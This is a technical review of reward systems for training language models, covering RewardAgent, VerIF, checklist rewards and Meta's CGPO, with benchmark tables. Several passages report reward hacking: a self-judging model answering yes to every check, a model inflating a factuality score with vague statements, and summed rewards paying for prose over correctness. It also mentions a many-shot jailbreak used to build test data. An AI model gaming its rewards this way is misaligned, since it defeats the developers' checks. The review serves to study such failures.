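RewardAgent's constraint module does not check soft constraints such as a friendly tone. VerIF, from the same Tsinghua group, checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. The group compared methods on IFBench, a set of 444 response pairs it had built for RewardAgent. In each pair, one response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one.

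| Method | Only hard constraints broken | Only soft constraints broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Several accuracies are below 50%, probably because tied scores count as wrong. Code cannot detect a broken soft constraint, so it usually gives both responses in those pairs the same score. QwQ-32B did especially badly on keywords and length, which require exact counting.

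VerIF trains on a dataset of 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To avoid impossible combinations, a language model listed constraints that existing responses already met. About 78% of the constraints are soft. The dataset also labels each constraint for checking by code or by a language model, so VerIF makes every routing decision before training, when people can inspect it.

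VerIF's code score is 1 only if the response meets all the hard constraints, and its language-model score is 1 only if the response meets all the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. A response that breaks one of five hard constraints loses 0.5 under VerIF and 0.2 under RewardAgent's average.

The group trained TULU 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with GRPO and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that code can check. The share of prompts on which the model met every constraint rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. TULU 3, which starts from the same model but trains on about 271,000 preference pairs and rewards from constraint code, reached 79.7%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely fell, and some rose.

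Code helped less in training than in comparing response pairs. The trained model still reached 81.7% on IFEval when QwQ-32B judged every constraint, but only 74.7% when code tested the hard constraints and nothing judged the soft ones. These results are weak support for a module like RewardAgent's that covers only hard constraints, even though IFEval is made up of hard constraints. However, most of the constraints in the training data were soft.

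Language-model judgments are slow. VerIF took about 180 seconds on eight high-end GPUs to score a batch of responses, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. To replace QwQ-32B, Peng and colleagues trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters on about 130,000 of its judgments. The smaller verifier took 120 seconds on a single GPU, and the model trained with it reached 80.0% on IFEval.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), by Dash, Clavier and colleagues, bases its reward on a checklist instead of code. DeepSeek-R1 turns each instruction into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response has exactly three bullet points. A language model answers each question, and the reward is the share of yes answers. Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B on instructions with the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests, and compared this reward with exact rule-based checks.

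| Reward used in training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.9 |
| Checklist judged by GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 |
| Checklist judged by GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 |
| Exact rule-based checks | 88.9 |

The language model recovered about three quarters of the gain from exact checks. Checklist quality mattered a great deal. In shorter runs with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the score was 75.1 with checklists that Command R7B wrote itself, 82.4 with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with lists of the true constraints. RewardAgent's first step, listing the constraints in an instruction, is probably as important, because its code can test only what is on the list.

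Dash and colleagues also explain when an average over several judgments is a better reward than one overall verdict. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of K judgments with independent errors has a variance of at most 1/(4K). The drawback is that averaging gives partial credit, so a response that meets two of three constraints earns 2/3 even if the user needs all three. In their tests, GPT-OSS-20B recognized a response that met every constraint only 47.7% of the time when it judged the whole response, but it recognized individual constraints that a response met 87.3% of the time. It also approved about 28% of the constraints that a response broke, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B did no better on those broken constraints.

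With the smaller judge, training on checklists gave a higher IFEval score than training on overall verdicts, 84.2 against 80.8. With the larger judge, the scores were nearly equal, at 85.0 and 85.6.

Dash and colleagues also had the model in training judge its own responses, so no separate verifier was needed. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1, because it could increase its reward by answering yes to every question. They then trained it on checklist items with known answers and on its own earlier judgments, and penalized it for answering yes about responses that failed. This version reached 77.0, well below the scores with a separate judge. RewardAgent avoids this problem if the language model in its modules is not the one in training.

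### What a module has to return

RewardAgent's judger adds up weighted scores, so each module has to score each response on a scale that suits its weight, with higher meaning better. The factuality and constraint modules return different kinds of output.

| Module | What it scores | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| RewardAgent, factuality | Two responses together | 0 or 1 for each in the text of the paper, 1 to 10 in the prompt |
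| RewardAgent, constraints | One response | Share of hard constraints met |
| FActScore | One response | Share of facts supported |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | One response | 0 or 1 |
| EAVer | One response | A label for each claim |
| VerIF | One response | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Soft-SVeRL's checklist reward | One response | Share of checklist items met |

Scores from a pairwise module are comparable only within the pair. The same biography might get 9 when compared with one that gives the wrong year and 5 when compared with one that avoids its errors. Choosing the best of 32 responses takes 31 comparisons in a knockout, or 496 to compare every pair, and the results may not form a consistent ranking. PPO and GRPO need a score for each response, so a developer has to combine the pairwise results into scores before using them, for example by counting wins.

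Scales matter even among modules that score one response at a time. Suppose the longer biography of Qomolangma has 30 facts, of which only the year of the ascent is wrong, and the shorter one has no errors. FActScore gives them 0.97 and 1.00. The longer response leads by 0.08 in ArmoRM's preference score, so with a weight of 1.0 on FActScore and no word limit, it would win despite the wrong year. The shorter response would win only if the weight exceeded 2.4. With a binary factuality score, the difference is 1 and the shorter response wins at the original weight. A developer who plugs EAVer into RewardAgent also has to choose between these scales, since EAVer's labels can be converted to either a share or a single 0 or 1.

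GRPO removes some of these problems of scale but not all. It computes each response's advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

where rᵢ is the total reward of response i and n is the number of responses to the prompt. Multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, but the formula does not rebalance the terms within the sum. If all the rewards are equal, GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. Binary scores make this more likely, and Chen and colleagues did not use theirs to build DPO pairs because so many prompts produced only zeros or only ones.

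A module also needs a score to return when it has nothing to check. For example, the router may call the constraint module for an instruction that has only soft constraints, which leaves no hard constraints to average. Any fixed score works when the system compares two responses to the same instruction, because both receive it. With FActScore, the choice matters because one response may contain 30 facts while the other is a refusal that contains none. A score of 1 would rank the refusal above any response with at least one error, and a score of 0 would rank it below a response whose facts are nearly all false.

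## How well RewardAgent works

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent by measuring how often it prefers the better of two responses, having it choose the best of 32, and using it to pick training pairs for DPO. They did not run any reinforcement learning.

### The test pairs

The pairs come from three benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, but Peng and colleagues used only the chat part, whose prompts involve knowledge of the world. GPT-4o wrote a correct response to each prompt and then a version with factual errors. To get the errors, Liu, Yao and colleagues used a many-shot jailbreak, a prompt full of examples that leads a model to do what it would normally refuse. Human annotators then confirmed that the first response was accurate and that the second contained an error.

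One reward model gave nearly the same score to two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that differed by one word. It scored the correct sentence, which used "superposition", 4.48 and the wrong one, which used "entanglement", 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong sentence 4.66.

RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard comparisons. The two responses share a style in the normal comparisons and differ in style in the others. In the hard ones, the responses can also differ greatly in length, since the short correct responses average 40 tokens and the wrong ones with Markdown average 489. Peng and colleagues used only the normal and hard comparisons, leaving out the easy ones, in which a bias towards length helps. This probably widens the gap between RewardAgent and ordinary reward models. Liu and colleagues' table lists 129 chat prompts, although their text mentions 183. Peng and colleagues'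 percentages fit 129, which makes 387 normal and 387 hard comparisons.

*JudgeBench* (2024), by Tan and colleagues, takes pairs of responses from difficult existing datasets and labels them by which response is objectively correct. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 350 pairs across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and that reward models reach only 59% to 64% accuracy. Peng and colleagues used the knowledge pairs. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 154 pairs, so each pair changes the score by about 0.65 points, and a difference of two or three points means little.

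Peng and colleagues built the third benchmark, IFBench, because they found none that tested whether a reward model prefers the response that obeys the constraints in an instruction. They started from 500 short instructions, and GPT-4o added three to five constraints to each, on content, style, length, keywords or format. Some of these are therefore soft constraints, which RewardAgent's code cannot test. After GPT-4o removed instructions that contradicted themselves, 444 remained. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each, and Peng and colleagues paired one that met every constraint with one that did not. The pairs fall into three groups by the number of constraints that the worse response breaks:

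| Group | Constraints broken | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Three or more | 47 |
| Normal | Two | 133 |
| Hard | One | 264 |

An automated check determined which constraints each response met, but Peng and colleagues do not explain how it worked. If it resembled RewardAgent's own constraint module, the two would make some of the same mistakes, so the module would look more accurate than it is.

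A different benchmark has had the same name since July 2025. Pyatkin and colleagues introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) to test whether a language model can follow kinds of constraints it did not see in training. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports that it has 294 prompts and 58 constraints, all of which code can check. It does not test how well a reward model chooses between responses, so its scores are not relevant to RewardAgent.

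Peng and colleagues chose the RM-Bench and JudgeBench subsets because the pairs depend on factual correctness, and they built IFBench around constraints. Every pair therefore tests something that one of RewardAgent's two modules was designed to check. This is a fair test of the modules, but it doesn't show how they affect the reward for a poem, a program or a request for medical help. Three of RewardAgent's seven authors also worked on RM-Bench, so two of the three benchmarks come at least partly from the group behind RewardAgent.

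### Scores on the three benchmarks

The table gives the accuracy of both versions of RewardAgent and several other systems. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest overall score of the six ordinary reward models in the comparison. GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 serve as LLM judges without tools. The IFBench column combines the three groups in proportion to their size.

| System | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench | Overall |
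|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.7 | 35.1 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 45.9 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 38.6 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent, Llama version | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini version | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 72.5 |

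The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent came first overall. It scored 16 points above ArmoRM, which supplies its preference score, and nearly 27 points above GPT-4o mini judging alone.

RewardAgent's largest gain is on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. ArmoRM alone chose the correct response in only 34.6% of them, well below chance, even though its formula corrects for verbosity. Adding the checks raised accuracy to 60.2% for the GPT-4o mini version and 53.5% for the Llama version. The factuality module's result can outweigh ArmoRM's bias toward long responses.

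RewardAgent's gain on IFBench depends on how many constraints the worse response breaks. ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 72.3% on the simple pairs to 59.5% on the hard ones, because a single broken constraint is easy to overlook. The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent scored 78.7% and 78.0%, because code that counts words finds a violation whether or not the response breaks other constraints. On the simple pairs, o3-mini (81.9%), GPT-4o (85.1%) and the Skywork model (87.2%) scored higher without any checks, but there are only 47 of these pairs, so each one is worth about two points.

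The Llama version gained much less. On JudgeBench it scored 52.9% against ArmoRM's 51.9%, a difference of one or two pairs, and both scores are close to chance. On IFBench it beat ArmoRM only on the hard pairs and was about two points worse on the simple and normal ones. Its factuality module depends on the knowledge stored in Llama3-8B Instruct, which seems to be too limited for JudgeBench's difficult questions.

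The overall score also favours RewardAgent slightly. Peng and colleagues describe it as the average of the three benchmarks, but their figures match that description only if the normal and hard parts of RM-Bench count as separate benchmarks, which gives RM-Bench half the weight. If the three benchmarks are weighted equally, the GPT-4o mini version still leads DeepSeek-R1, 72.3 to 69.8, but the Llama version falls from just above o3-mini to below it, 62.1 to 64.6.

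Peng and colleagues conclude that RewardAgent is cost-efficient because its Llama version beats larger reward models and GPT-4o without extra training data. They do not report running times or the cost of a judgment. RewardAgent makes several language-model calls for each pair, whereas an ordinary reward model needs a single pass over each response.

### Memory against search

Peng and colleagues also ran both versions with Google search in place of the language model's memory. The overall score fell from 72.5 to 70.3 for the GPT-4o mini version and from 63.2 to 62.5 for the Llama version.

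| Version and evidence | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, memory | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, search | 84.2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama, memory | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, search | 76.0 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 68.9 |

Most of the GPT-4o mini version's drop in score is on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained noise or irrelevant text, and leave a detailed analysis for later work. Their explanation is plausible for JudgeBench, since search results may not be enough to answer a question that requires several steps of reasoning. But search improved the Llama version's JudgeBench score and lowered its RM-Bench scores.

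Relying on memory also works unusually well on RM-Bench. GPT-4o wrote the correct responses and then altered them, so it knew most of the facts, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same developer, probably knows many of them too. The result is weak evidence about recent events or obscure people, where a model's memory is likely to be missing or wrong. Zheng and colleagues' figures on how readily language models without search accept unsupported claims are a reason not to generalize from it.

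Search also changed the results on IFBench, which tests whether responses follow constraints. For the GPT-4o mini version, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 68.1% on the simple pairs and rose from 69.2% to 80.5% on the normal pairs. Search can affect only the factuality module, so either the router called that module for a fair number of IFBench instructions or the scores vary a lot between runs. Peng and colleagues report one figure per setting and no measure of variation, so it is hard to tell which.

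### Replacing the modules with a single score

Peng and colleagues tested what each module contributes by replacing it with a single step in which the same language model scores the response directly. Replacing both modules reduces RewardAgent to a simple combination of ArmoRM and an LLM judge. Bold marks cases where a replacement did better than the full system.

| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
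|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini version** | | | |
| Full system | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Factuality module replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Constraint module replaced | **74.7** | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| **Llama version** | | | |
| Full system | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Factuality module replaced | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Constraint module replaced | 58.0 | **57.5** | 57.2 |
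| Both replaced | 44.8 | **55.5** | 57.2 |

Each module helps most on the benchmarks that test what it checks. Replacing the factuality module lowered the score of the GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent by 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench, but only 2 on IFBench. Replacing the constraint module lowered its IFBench score by 15 points. The language model is the same throughout, so the gain comes from how the module uses it. GPT-4o mini often misses an error when asked directly for a score, but can identify it when given a specific contradiction to resolve.

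Removing a module did not lower every score, although Peng and colleagues summarize the table by saying that it leads to a significant drop in performance. When a direct score replaced the constraint module, the GPT-4o mini version improved on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 74.7%, and the Llama version improved on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 57.5%. The Llama version also did better on JudgeBench with both modules replaced. These differences are small, about seven pairs in the case of 57.5%, and may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that these benchmarks test facts, so the constraint module has little to contribute, and if the router calls it anyway, its code may test something the user did not ask for. When Peng and colleagues chose the module for each benchmark by hand, every score rose, so the router accounts for some of the remaining errors.

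One row shows the opposite pattern. Replacing the constraint module lowered the Llama version's score on RM-Bench by 8 points, even though RM-Bench should have few constraints to check. The drop probably comes from what replaced the module. A constraint module that finds nothing wrong gives both responses the same score and does no harm, but a direct score from a weak judge can favour the wrong response. Llama3-8B Instruct is a very weak judge in this comparison, scoring 11.3% overall on its own. That is so far below chance that the scoring probably counted ties or unusable replies as wrong.

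The ablation thus compares each module with a rival score, and does not show the effect of removing the term from the sum. It also changes several things at once. The factuality module reads the two responses together, looks for a contradiction and produces evidence before scoring, whereas a direct score does none of this. A developer who wanted a module that used less compute would need to know which of these steps matters most. Reading the two responses together might account for much of the gain, even without separate evidence.

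### Choosing the best of 32 responses

Accuracy on pairs matters to a developer mainly because it should lead to better responses or better models. Liu and colleagues tested this link for RM-Bench. They used PPO to train a language model with each of four reward models, which differed in their training data, and compared the reward models' RM-Bench scores with the trained models' results on mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. This is suggestive evidence at best that a better RM-Bench score leads to a better model, so it helps that Peng and colleagues also tested RewardAgent in use.

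Peng and colleagues first used RewardAgent for best-of-n selection. Llama3-8B Instruct wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward system chose one. A second experiment used GPT-4o to write the responses. For prompts, they sampled 500 general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and counted a response as correct only if it exactly matched the stored answer. The other prompts came from IFEval and CELLO, which test whether a response follows instructions.

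The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent chose better responses than ArmoRM did, and selecting the right module by hand improved the results further. The trend was the same when GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, wrote the responses. A judge built on a weaker model can thus be useful to a stronger one, at least when its job is to run a word count or compare two short answers.

These tasks suit RewardAgent even better than the benchmark pairs do. ArmoRM has almost nothing to assess in a one-line answer to a trivia question, since there is no style or structure to prefer. IFEval uses code to determine the final score, and RewardAgent writes code to predict it. The paper does not specify how the factuality module, which scores responses in pairs, ranked 32 of them. The method could affect both the compute required and the result.

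### Training with DPO

Peng and colleagues chose DPO for the training test because reinforcement learning takes more computing power. They started from a version of Zephyr-7B trained only on example responses. A reward system scored several responses to each instruction, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. The experiment used the Llama version of RewardAgent, which runs entirely on open models.

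Some of the responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses to each instruction, written by various language models. GPT-4 had already labelled its pairs. For the on-policy data, Zephyr-7B itself wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback instructions. In the table, MMLU-Pro is a test of academic knowledge, TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10.

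| Source of the training pairs | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 28.8 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 29.3 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 29.9 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 30.5 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| On-policy, ArmoRM | 30.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
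| On-policy, RewardAgent | 31.3 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

On the on-policy data, RewardAgent beat ArmoRM on every test. The model trained on RewardAgent's pairs scored 55.3 on TriviaQA, 58.2 on IFEval and 65.7 on CELLO, while the model trained on ArmoRM's pairs scored 51.6, 52.7 and 58.1. Before any DPO training, the model scored 54.8 on TriviaQA, so training on ArmoRM's choices made it worse at factual questions, and training on RewardAgent's choices left it about where it started. RewardAgent's benefit on this test was mostly to prevent a loss. On IFEval and CELLO, the model trained with RewardAgent improved on both the original model and the one trained with ArmoRM.

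On UltraFeedback, RewardAgent's pairs gave better results than ArmoRM's on MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and IFEval, and slightly worse ones on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench. The original GPT-4 labels did better than RewardAgent's data on CELLO and MT-Bench, although Peng and colleagues claim that RewardAgent's data consistently beat them. Results probably differ between the two sources because UltraFeedback's responses come from models of different ability, so an ordinary reward model can often tell a good response from a bad one by general quality. Eight responses from the same model are more alike, and a wrong date or a missed word limit may be the main difference between them.

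Most of the differences are a few points, and the table gives one score per setting, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with repeated training. But each pair of settings differs only in the reward system, and RewardAgent scores higher in every on-policy comparison.

DPO is also a less demanding test of a reward system than reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues scored a fixed set of responses once and then trained on the result, so the model could not try out responses, see the reward and adjust. In reinforcement learning, a model does this many thousands of times and can find weaknesses that never show up in a set of ordinary responses. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, learned to inflate its factuality score with vague and obviously true statements. Peng's Tsinghua group later used reinforcement learning in VerIF, which also checks constraints with code but lacks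 RewardAgent's router and factuality module. RewardAgent's sum of three terms has not been tested with reinforcement learning.

### A comparison with later judges

In their 2026 survey, You and colleagues compared eight reward systems, including the Llama version of RewardAgent, on the full versions of RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They found "no uniform agentic advantage", where an agentic judge is one that gathers evidence or carries out specific checks before giving its verdict.

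Five of the eight systems are agentic: RewardAgent, Themis, TIR-Judge, Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent. TIR-Judge was trained with reinforcement learning to run code while it judges. Multi-Agent Verification uses several verifiers, each of which approves or rejects one aspect of a response. VerifiAgent picks a tool to suit the type of reasoning. The other three, RRM, RM-R1 and Think-RM, were trained to reason at length before they judge, and use no tools. All are based on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

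| System | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, chat only | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, knowledge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With checks or tools** | | | | | |
| TIR-Judge | 89.1 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| RewardAgent, Llama version | 87.6 | 64.9 | 60.0 | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 41.3 | 45.5 | 41.6 |
| Themis | 52.0 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
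| **Reasoning only** | | | | | |
| Think-RM | 86.0 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| RM-R1 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 64.0 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| RRM | 82.2 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 67.0 | 64.3 |

RewardAgent came second on RewardBench, sixth on RM-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Its good result on RewardBench is probably due more to ArmoRM than to the checks. Wang and colleagues reported 89.0 for ArmoRM alone, so the checks may have lowered the score by a point or so, although the two averages may weight the parts of the benchmark differently.

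RewardAgent does not do well on the parts that suit its modules either. Two of the three reasoning models beat it on the chat part of RM-Bench, and all three beat it on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, by 17 points or more. It also scored lower than in its original paper, by Peng and colleagues. Their figures for the normal and hard chat comparisons average 66.4%, and adding the easy comparisons, where a preference for length helps, should raise that average. The figure from You and colleagues, which probably includes the easy comparisons, is 60.0%. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, You and colleagues got 47.0% against the original 52.9%, but they list 620 pairs in JudgeBench instead of 350 and may have used a larger set.

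The way You and colleagues assembled the table may explain part of the gap between RewardAgent and its rivals. They copied the scores of TIR-Judge, RRM, RM-R1 and Think-RM from published papers, and ran the other four systems from their public code. On both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, every copied score is higher than every score from their own runs. Developers usually tune a system before they publish its results, and someone who runs the code later may miss a setting. The survey also leaves out the GPT-4o mini version, which scored 9 points higher overall in the original tests and 15 points higher on JudgeBench.

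Even with these allowances, the results in the table weaken the case for RewardAgent's particular design. Its checks are prompts for small models from 2024 that were not trained in verification. Reasoning models trained to judge matched or beat it on most measures without using outside evidence. TIR-Judge, which combines such training with tools, scored far higher than the others on RM-Bench. Much of its lead comes from mathematics, where it scored 91.9% and RewardAgent, which has no mathematics module, scored 58.3%.

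You et al. caution that these benchmarks only partly measure the ability to seek evidence. The responses are fixed, and a well-trained model can often pick the better one in a pair by reasoning about the text alone. The benchmarks also cannot separate the effect of tool use from that of planning or of how a judge combines its findings. The researchers call for tests designed to show when looking for evidence makes a verdict more reliable.

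## Mixture of Judges and Step 3.5 Flash: checks chosen by type of task

RewardAgent's router reads each instruction and decides which checks to run. In training, developers often don't need a router, because the prompts come from known sources, such as a set of mathematics problems or a log of user chats. They can assign checks to each kind of prompt once and keep them throughout training. Meta published a system of this sort in September 2024, a few months before RewardAgent.

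### Meta's Mixture of Judges

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) introduced Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method for training one model on several tasks at once. They call its verification modules judges, and the full set the Mixture of Judges. The usual method was to score every prompt with the same fixed-weight sum of several reward models. Xu and colleagues object that the same weights cannot suit every prompt. A reward that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but still encourage risky answers to dangerous ones.

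CGPO sorts prompts into categories that do not overlap. Developers can do this while they collect the data, or they can have a language model sort the prompts using definitions of the categories. Each category gets its own reward model and its own modules.

| Category | Reward model | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | Style, false refusal, and factuality for questions with a stored answer |
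| Instruction following | Helpfulness | Code that tests hard constraints |
| Mathematics and code | Helpfulness | Comparison with a stored answer, or unit tests |
| Engagement | Engagement | Style, false refusal |
| Harmful intent | Safety | Safety classifier |

The categories partly reflect what the developers wanted to improve. General chat and engagement both draw on real users' messages to chatbots, but general chat rewards helpfulness, while engagement rewards responses that users are likely to approve of.

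The rule-based modules rely on information that the developers store with each prompt. For a mathematics problem, this is the answer, which the module compares with the last sentence of the response. For a programming exercise, it is a set of unit tests. For instruction following, it is a list of formal requirements, such as a number of paragraphs or a ban on commas. Llama 3.0 70B wrote each of these prompts from a topic and up to three requirements, so CGPO's module always has the right list, whereas RewardAgent has to work out the requirements from the instruction and can miss one.

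Language models handle the checks that rules cannot. For factuality, Llama 3.0 70B takes the question, the stored answer and the response, and checks whether the response contains the stored answer. Because this check needs a stored answer, Xu and colleagues use it only on two sets of questions with known answers, and the other chat prompts get no factual check. For safety, they use LlamaGuard2, a model trained to recognize unsafe content. To reduce randomness, all the language-model modules compare the probabilities of the two verdicts instead of sampling one.

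The false refusal module is a smaller Llama model trained to recognize refusals. Its only input is the response, so it can't determine whether a refusal was justified, and its verdict makes sense only if every prompt in the category is harmless. If a dangerous request were classified as general chat, the module would penalize the model for correctly declining it.

### How a violation changes the reward

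A response violates the constraints if it fails any one of its category's modules. CGPO then ignores the preference score and sets the reward to zero:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every module} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the category's reward model, σ is the logistic function, and ȳ is a baseline response to the same instruction, either a good response from the training data or one the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. The first line estimates the probability that a person would prefer y to the baseline. Xu and colleagues use this probability because raw scores for different prompts can be on different scales, and a policy-gradient algorithm uses the size of the reward.

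One of their examples shows why a gate is useful. The problem asks for 9 · (12/7) · (−35/36), which is −15. Their reward model gave 4.75 to a solution that ended in 15 and 4.59 to one that ended in −15. With a hypothetical baseline score of 4.00, the formula without the gate would give the wrong solution 0.68 and the right one 0.64. With the gate, the wrong solution would get 0 and the right one would still get 0.64.

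CGPO adjusts the rewards twice more before it updates the model. It first shrinks the reward of any response that the model has become much more likely to write than it was at the start of training, which limits how far the model can drift. It then subtracts the average reward of the batch. A response that failed a module ends up below the average, so training makes it less likely.

Xu and colleagues also built two versions that use the same pass-or-fail verdicts differently. One discards every response that fails and trains the model to write responses like the highest-scoring one that remains. *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025), which applies CGPO to mathematics, describes the method as a generalized best-of-n. The other version builds DPO pairs from the best response that passes and the worst response that fails.

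The category also determines how hard CGPO optimizes. For mathematics, code and instruction following, where the modules are precise, Xu and colleagues let the model move further from its starting point and sample more responses per prompt. For general chat, where the checks are less reliable, they keep the model closer to that point.

### A gate compared with a weighted sum

RewardAgent adds its checks to the preference score, and CGPO multiplies the preference score by 0 or 1. The table compares the two methods on four invented responses to a mathematics problem. The preference score ranges from 0 to 1, and the sum gives the preference score and the check a weight of 1 each.

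| Response | Preference | Reward with a gate | Reward with a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well written | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Correct, badly written | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, well written | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, badly written | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both methods rank the correct responses above the wrong ones, so best-of-n would choose the same response from these four. They differ in what they reward during reinforcement learning. With the sum, writing a solution well adds 0.7 to the reward, whether or not the solution is correct. If the model can rarely solve a problem, better prose is the easiest way for it to raise its reward. With the gate, better prose raises the reward only if the answer is correct.

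*ReCode* (2025) makes the same argument for code. It combines test results with a learned score for the model's reasoning, and warns that if the two were summed linearly, the model could inflate the reasoning score without writing better programs. Its training method therefore makes the reasoning reward conditional on the program running successfully.

Summing rewards also causes a problem in GRPO. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that the model tends to improve the rewards that vary a lot and neglect those that vary little. In a translation task, the model raised its readability score and neglected consistency with the source text. MO-GRPO normalizes the rewards so that each contributes equally. This helps when the rewards should be balanced, as readability and consistency may be, but a developer usually wants a correctness check to count for more than style.

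The gate also has drawbacks. It gives the same zero to a response that breaks one of three constraints and to one that breaks all three, so the model gets no credit for coming close. It also gives the badly written correct solution only 0.2 more than a wrong one, while the sum gives it at least 0.3 more and usually a full point more. If the reward model judges mathematics poorly, as in the example above, it can still take away most of the credit for a right answer.

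Any module in a gate can also do harm, because one false alarm cancels the whole reward. Suppose a category has three modules and each wrongly rejects 5% of good responses, independently of the others. The gate would then give about 14% of good responses zero reward. This is a strong reason to attach only the modules that a category needs.

CGPO's mathematics module predictably raises a false alarm when a model solves a problem but states the answer in an unexpected format, because the module cannot find the answer. The coding module has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues accept these errors because they also train the model to follow the requested format.

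### What the modules contributed

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 model for 600 steps with each version of CGPO. They compared the results with PPO, which used a single reward model trained on all the preference data. The table gives percentages. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and "no examples" means the prompt contains no solved problems for the model to imitate.

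| Measure | Before | PPO | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, filtered best-of-n | CGPO, DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| IFEval | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Unsafe responses | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

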